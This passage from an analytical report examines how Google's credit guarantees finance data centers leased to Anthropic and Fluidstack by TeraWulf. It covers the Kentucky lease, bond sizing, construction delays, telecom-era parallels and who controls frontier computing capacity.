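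Defenders of these deals usually reply that people outside the loop pay for the product. Cloud marketplaces, where businesses buy Claude through providers such as Amazon, supplied 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. This demand is real, though much of it arrives through companies that also invest in Anthropic and sell it computing. It doesn't settle the dispute, because a lab with many customers can still owe more for computing than they pay it. The Broadcom notes suggest that Anthropic, or at least its lenders, did not want to rely on customer revenue for all of the chip rent.

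A second complaint concerns debt. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, calls the guarantees the clearest sign yet that the AI industry finances its growth "by moving risk off the books". Alphabet's signed and promised backstops of $75.7 billion equal 77 percent of its long-term debt in June. Anyone can find the total in the accounts, so the risk isn't exactly hidden. But outsiders can't find how much of the total depends on each lab, which they would need to know to judge the risk of many defaults at once.

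Alphabet's defenders point out that Google can use the buildings, which is a strong argument while computing is scarce. Alphabet clearly wanted more space. In June it agreed to pay about $5.8 billion for a short-term lease, and by September it had signed $130.5 billion of leases for its own use that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers and energy infrastructure.

In a slump, Alphabet would still have to honor its own leases and $924.4 billion of purchase commitments while taking over buildings its customers no longer wanted. Google might use the guaranteed buildings and cancel or delay others, but the loss would then appear elsewhere in its business.

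The $815 million liability is tiny compared with Alphabet's operating cash flow, but this is less reassuring now that Alphabet spends all of the cash on construction and equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, its capital spending was 121 percent of operating cash flow, leaving free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). A $5.2 billion European fine accounted for more than half of the shortfall.

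Alphabet can cover such gaps as long as investors are willing to buy its shares and bonds. Alphabet (2026) expected to raise about $85 billion from a share sale in June. Rating agencies and analysts still considered its finances strong enough for the guarantees, according to 张, and Jordan Chalfin, who leads technology research at CreditSights, was similarly unconcerned. That view seems right for Alphabet's creditors, but Alphabet's finances are a weaker guide to the risks facing TeraWulf's shareholders or lenders to a building that isn't finished.

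Google executives believe that future revenue from TPU sales will far exceed the obligations from the guarantees, according to two people with direct knowledge of the company's decisions cited by 张 in The Information. The claim is plausible, but Google should instead compare the extra profit from those sales, after the cost of making the chips, with the expected loss on the guarantees. Any payouts would also probably come in the years when Google sells the fewest chips.

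### The telecom loans of 2000, Nvidia and Meta

In the telecom boom of the late 1990s, equipment makers lent young network companies money to buy equipment. Lucent, one of the largest equipment makers, had committed about $8 billion to customer financing by 2000. One borrower, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001. When such customers failed, Lucent lost both the loans and future sales to them.

Google's position is safer in some respects, because it has a large advertising business and a building with power has more possible uses than a failed company's network equipment. But the telecom bust shows that real demand does not protect lenders. Internet traffic kept growing after 2000, while many of the companies that had built networks for it went bankrupt.

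Other technology companies take similar risks in different forms. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy, through April 2032, cloud capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Later that year it disclosed a guarantee of up to $860 million on a partner's data center lease, which closely resembles Google's backstops. Both Nvidia and Google support companies that buy or host their chips.

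Meta's guarantee for its Hyperion data center in Louisiana covers part of the risk that the buildings lose value, whereas Google's guarantees cover the risk that another company stops paying. Meta is itself the tenant at Hyperion, and its leases initially run for only four years. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value, Meta must pay the owners a capped amount.

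In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that an AI bust was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis, because technology companies had not relied heavily on debt. But in December the Bank of England warned that growing links between AI companies and credit markets could turn a fall in share prices into losses for lenders. Gourinchas's argument now applies less to Alphabet, whose debt rose from $23.6 billion to $98 billion in the year to June 2026. Alphabet's guarantees also encourage much weaker companies to borrow.

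### Evidence that would distinguish a bubble

Anthropic's accounts may provide the best test of the critics' argument. The company filed its *Form S-1* (2026) in October to sell shares to the public, and would report its results every quarter once listed. If cash from customers grows fast enough to pay for computing without new notes from Broadcom or investment from Google, the circular financing will matter much less. If revenue grows but suppliers finance a rising share of Anthropic's bills, the critics will have a stronger case.

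Landlords' borrowing costs would also help show whether lenders expect Fluidstack to pay its rent. If lenders financed similar buildings for Fluidstack without a backstop, at only slightly higher interest rates, that would suggest they do. So far, lenders' willingness to buy Google-backed bonds mostly shows that they trust Google.

A tenant's default would directly test the value of the buildings. If a new tenant quickly agreed to pay close to the old rent without another guarantee, this would suggest the lenders had financed a useful building. A long vacancy or a much lower rent would suggest Google's guarantee had supported more construction than the market needed.

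## July to December 2026: the Anthropic lease in Kentucky, and who builds frontier capacity

On July 6, 2026, TeraWulf announced a 20-year lease with Anthropic, without Fluidstack as an intermediary. The campus, called Justified Data, is on the site of a former aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky. According to TeraWulf (2026), it will have about 401 MW of critical IT load, slightly more than Fluidstack's three buildings at Lake Mariner combined, and Anthropic will pay about $19 billion over the term. TeraWulf describes the campus only as AI infrastructure, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic will train models there or serve customers.

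TeraWulf also wrote that the lease would further expand its relationship with Anthropic. That is consistent with Epoch AI's view that Anthropic is the user at Lake Mariner. *TeraWulf Seeks $3.5 Billion to Build Data Center for Anthropic* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports this as fact.

The rent in Kentucky averages about $2.4 million per megawatt a year, compared with $1.85 million for the first two buildings at Lake Mariner. But if rent rises every year, a longer lease has a higher average even when the starting rent is the same. With annual increases of 3 percent at both campuses, the first year's rent would be $1.76 million per megawatt in Kentucky and $1.61 million at Lake Mariner, a gap of 9 percent instead of 28 percent.

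TeraWulf also expects construction to cost more in Kentucky, at $10–12 million per megawatt compared with $8.9 million at Lake Mariner. On the same assumptions, the first year's rent is about 16 percent of the construction cost in Kentucky and 18 percent at Lake Mariner. The main advantage of the Kentucky lease for TeraWulf is ten more years of rent.

### A backstop that may last only months

In July TeraWulf said it expected an investment-grade company to support the lease, and in November it named Google. *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Google signed three credit support agreements covering the leases on the three buildings. If Anthropic defaults once the support is in effect, Google must either take over the lease or make a payment that reduces TeraWulf's debt. Griffin reports that Fleury, the finance chief, described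 these terms on the November earnings call. They resemble the terms at Lake Mariner.

Google receives a fee for this backstop instead of warrants. Anthropic and TeraWulf both pay the fee, according to *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026), which relays *Financial Times* reporting. Fleury said that TeraWulf can recover the cost from its tenant, so Anthropic may end up paying all of it. TeraWulf's shareholders give up much less than they did for the Lake Mariner backstop, which took about 14 percent of the company.

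The timing is also different. Google's cover on each lease begins when TeraWulf delivers the last data hall under that lease. It ends once Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months, which TeraWulf expects in 2028. TeraWulf plans to deliver the buildings between late 2027 and the second quarter of 2028, so the cover's start and end dates would be close together. The table shows how long the cover would last for a building finished at the start or end of the delivery period.

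| Anthropic completes three months at the required rating | Building finished at the end of December 2027 | Building finished at the end of June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2028 | 3 months | None |
| End of September 2028 | 9 months | 3 months |
| End of December 2028 | 12 months | 6 months |
| Never | Up to the full 20 years | Up to the full 20 years |

If TeraWulf is right about the rating, Google will support the rent for at most about a year of a 20-year lease, and possibly not at all for the last building. Lenders should still value Google's promise, because once a building is finished, either Google or a highly rated Anthropic will be responsible for the rent, and lenders don't have to guess in 2026 which it will be.

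Google's support still leaves the lenders with two gaps. Google owes nothing while the buildings are under construction, as at Lake Mariner. Its support could also end after Anthropic holds the required rating for three months, and Anthropic could later be downgraded. Unless a downgrade revives Google's support, the lenders would then depend on a weakening tenant for most of the lease.

Anthropic may also take longer to get the rating. According to Faisal, Blackstone has told investors that Anthropic may not get one straight after listing. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed on November 19, but it has promised to spend very large sums on computing. If Anthropic never gets the rating, Google could remain exposed until the 2040s to a tenant that the agencies consider risky. Many of Google's other guarantees also depend on Anthropic.

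### The $5 billion bond

On December 4 TeraWulf was preparing to sell about $5 billion of high-yield bonds through Morgan Stanley and to add about $1 billion of its own money. The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026) reported that the sale was expected to launch within days. The bonds did not yet have a rating or a price. Fleury said it was too early to discuss pricing, but he cited good early feedback from investors and a yield of about 7 percent on the company's first project bond.

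The $6 billion total is well above the development cost of $4–4.5 billion that Moadel reports. TeraWulf's range of $10–12 million per megawatt implies $4.0–4.8 billion. Interest during construction probably explains part of the gap between these estimates and the total. At Lake Mariner, WULF Compute made its first half-yearly interest payment in April 2026, before it had collected any rent from Fluidstack's buildings. At 7 percent, interest on $5 billion of bonds would be $350 million a year, or about $525 million over the 18 months to mid-2028.

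A reserve for six months' interest would add $175 million, and bankers' fees might add $75 million, though both are assumptions. That leaves $0.4 billion to $1.2 billion, which could pay for power infrastructure or cover overruns.

In July TeraWulf was seeking only about $3.5 billion of debt. Faisal treats the increase as a sign of rapidly rising AI infrastructure costs, but also reports that the earlier figure was for the first phases of the campus. That figure is 70 percent of the new amount, roughly what two of the three buildings would need, so most of the increase may come from financing the whole campus at once.

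TeraWulf raised much of its own contribution before it had a tenant. In March 2026 it arranged a $500 million bridge loan to start work until longer-term financing arrived, according to a filing quoted by Boardroom Alpha. In April it sold 54.5 million shares at $19 each, raising about $1.04 billion to fund Hawesville, repay the bridge loan and cover other uses, according to 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026). The shares closed at $11.70 on November 4, a price at which TeraWulf would have had to sell 62 percent more shares to raise the same amount.

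The long lease makes so much debt possible. If TeraWulf keeps 85 percent of the rent, its long-term target, and the rent rises by 3 percent a year, the campus would earn about $600 million in its first full year. Repaying $5 billion over 20 years at 7 percent would take $472 million a year, which that income would cover. Repaying it over ten years would take $712 million a year, more than the campus would earn in an average year of its first decade.

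Lenders therefore need rent from the late 2030s and 2040s, when Google's support may have long since ended. If the bonds mature sooner, TeraWulf will have to refinance them, and the new lenders will face the same question about Anthropic.

### Promised and actual deliveries

Lake Mariner is the best evidence of whether TeraWulf can finish the Kentucky campus on time. The original plan was for 40 MW in the first half of 2026 and more than 200 MW by the end of the year, according to Particle.news' *TeraWulf Advances to Execution on Google-Backed $3.7 B AI Hosting Deal*. After Fluidstack leased the third building, TeraWulf said in its 2025 results that Fluidstack's 380 MW would start in 2026.

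| Building | Promise | Position in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CB-3, about 42 MW | 40 MW in the first half of 2026 | First hall ready in late June, second in mid-July |
| CB-4, 168 MW | By the end of 2026. In August, TeraWulf expected the first rent in late September. | Two of four halls had power and equipment but paid no rent yet. TeraWulf expected all four by the end of the year. |
| CB-5, 168 MW | During 2026 | TeraWulf expected to finish by the end of March 2027 |

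These delays are modest. If TeraWulf finishes CB-4 by the end of December, it will meet its original promise of 200 MW in 2026. But at the time of its November call, more than a year after the first leases, only about a ninth of Fluidstack's capacity was earning rent.

On the August call, Khan, the technology chief, said the main difficulties behind the delays were a shortage of electricians and changes to the electrical and cooling design during construction. TeraWulf hired a second electrical contractor and planned for about 1,000 electricians at the peak. The design changes adapted the buildings to the tenant's latest hardware. Money did not cause the delays, since TeraWulf had sold its $3.2 billion of bonds in October 2025.

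In July, Fluidstack agreed to later dates in amendments that also raised its rent. TeraWulf is contributing about $150 million to fitting out the buildings and expects more than $300 million of additional rent in return over ten years. Fluidstack wanted many of the changes, so the later dates alone make TeraWulf look somewhat less reliable than it was.

TeraWulf has hired the engineering company Fluor to design and build all three Kentucky buildings under a contract with cost and schedule protections. In November the two companies were still settling the guaranteed maximum price. The drawings were about 90 percent complete, and TeraWulf had secured more than 80 percent of the equipment with long delivery times. The project was well prepared, but its expected completion date had already moved from early 2028 to the second quarter of that year.

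### What Google's credit can speed up

TeraWulf sold its bonds for Lake Mariner two months after signing the first Fluidstack leases. In Kentucky, it had not launched its bond sale five months after signing the lease with Anthropic, a far larger company than Fluidstack. It waited four of those months for Google's agreement. The delay suggests that lenders still wanted Google's support, or would have charged much more without it.

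Work on the site continued during the wait, and by November contractors were installing the pilings. TeraWulf could pay for early work with money from the share sale and the bridge loan, which it could not have done on this scale in 2025. Google's credit probably saves the most time for a developer with no other source of money.

Google's backstop on the lease helps finance the buildings, but someone must still pay for the chips and other computing equipment. Epoch AI's estimate for the first two Lake Mariner buildings implies that this equipment costs about $30 million per megawatt. At that rate, filling the Kentucky campus would cost another $12 billion, twice the planned bond and equity combined.

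Prager, the chief executive, told analysts in August that power and grid connections, not demand, limit AI infrastructure. He has an interest in saying so, because TeraWulf's main asset is sites with power. Jed Dorsheimer, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, similarly calls power "the constraint on AI compute" in *TeraWulf Inc Research Initiation*. At Lake Mariner, which already had a large grid connection, electricians were scarcer than power.

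Muskie, another TeraWulf site in Kentucky, supports his argument better. The local utility plans to deliver the first 500 MW there from late 2028, after building a substation. The next 500 MW needs new generation, and the utility's proposed gas plant would not be ready until 2031. TeraWulf hopes to get some of that power earlier, in 2029. A guarantee on a tenant's rent would do little to shorten this schedule. Alphabet's separate guarantees for power equipment might help at some sites.

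Google can't guarantee local consent either. *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* (Skibell, 2026) reports opposition to the Hawesville site. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on data centers in 2026. TeraWulf says the order will not delay Lake Mariner because the Fluidstack buildings already have their permits, but later projects may not have that protection. In Texas, the governor-elect has promised a moratorium on data centers.

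### Who owns and controls the computing

Several companies share control of each campus. The table compares the Fluidstack buildings at Lake Mariner with Hawesville. The Lake Mariner entries for chips and end user are Epoch AI's assessment.

| | Lake Mariner | Hawesville |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the buildings | Akela Data, a TeraWulf subsidiary | TeraWulf, through its subsidiaries |
| Tenant | Fluidstack | Anthropic |
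| Owner of the chips | AI XPV Platform | Not named in TeraWulf's announcement |
| Who decides how to use the space | Fluidstack, under its contracts with customers | Anthropic |
| Developer of the models | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who may take over after the tenant defaults | Google, and possibly two unnamed property providers | Google, while its backstop is in effect |

Anthropic has a stronger position in Kentucky than at Lake Mariner, where it could lose its space if Fluidstack failed. In Kentucky it has its own contract with the landlord, and Google can take over the lease only if Anthropic itself defaults. In exchange, Anthropic owes the rent for 20 years whether or not it needs the space.

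TeraWulf gains a direct relationship with its customer, which Prager presents as central to the company's strategy, but it also becomes more dependent on Anthropic. If Anthropic is the user at both campuses, its failure would threaten nearly all of TeraWulf's contracted rent.

Fluidstack leads the investors who agreed in July to buy TeraWulf's majority stake in Abernathy, and it is also the tenant there. Google would therefore be backing rent that Fluidstack owes to a landlord led by Fluidstack. Fluidstack's lenders may not mind, since they still have Google's promise, but the arrangement leaves fewer independent companies to notice if something goes wrong.

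### Does the structure spread control or concentrate it?

At Lake Mariner, Google's credit let TeraWulf build much more than it could have financed alone. Anthropic gained access to a site without having to find or build one.

The case is weaker in Kentucky. The $6 billion financing equals about 7 percent of what Anthropic raised in November, so Anthropic could have paid for the campus itself. But it had not yet listed when it signed the lease or when Google agreed to support the lease, and it may prefer to spend its cash on chips and research. Google's support now looks more like a way for Anthropic to save money than something it needs in order to build.

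Google's backing also gives it influence over what gets built. Prager said Google had asked for the Abernathy venture, according to BitcoinMiningStock. Google chooses which landlords and tenants to support, and it has a commercial reason to prefer projects that will use its TPUs. A lab that wants other chips, or that competes more closely with Google, may find it harder to get the same help. This influence matters more from day to day than the right to take over a lease, which Google can use only after a default.

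Share prices are little help in measuring the advantage. On November 4, when TeraWulf announced the Kentucky backstop, its shares were down 4 percent in afternoon trading while Cipher's were down 18 percent. The promised moratorium explains this gap better than Moadel's suggestion that Google's support may have cushioned TeraWulf, because Cipher also has a Google-backed lease and its development sites are all in Texas.

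Google's guarantees covered 2.4 gigawatts in the summer of 2026. If that count excluded the Kentucky site, including it would raise the total by about a sixth. CB-3, one of the few completed buildings, accounts for less than 2 percent of the 2.4 gigawatts, so today's models depend very little on Google's credit. The models of 2027 and 2028 may depend on it much more.

Even then, other routes will remain. Alphabet's signed leases for its own future use are worth nearly three times its signed backstops, and Anthropic also has a large contract with Amazon. Google's credit probably matters most to Anthropic and the smaller landlords that serve it. The rating clause gives Anthropic a way to reduce that dependence, since with a strong rating of its own it could sign the next lease without Google's support.
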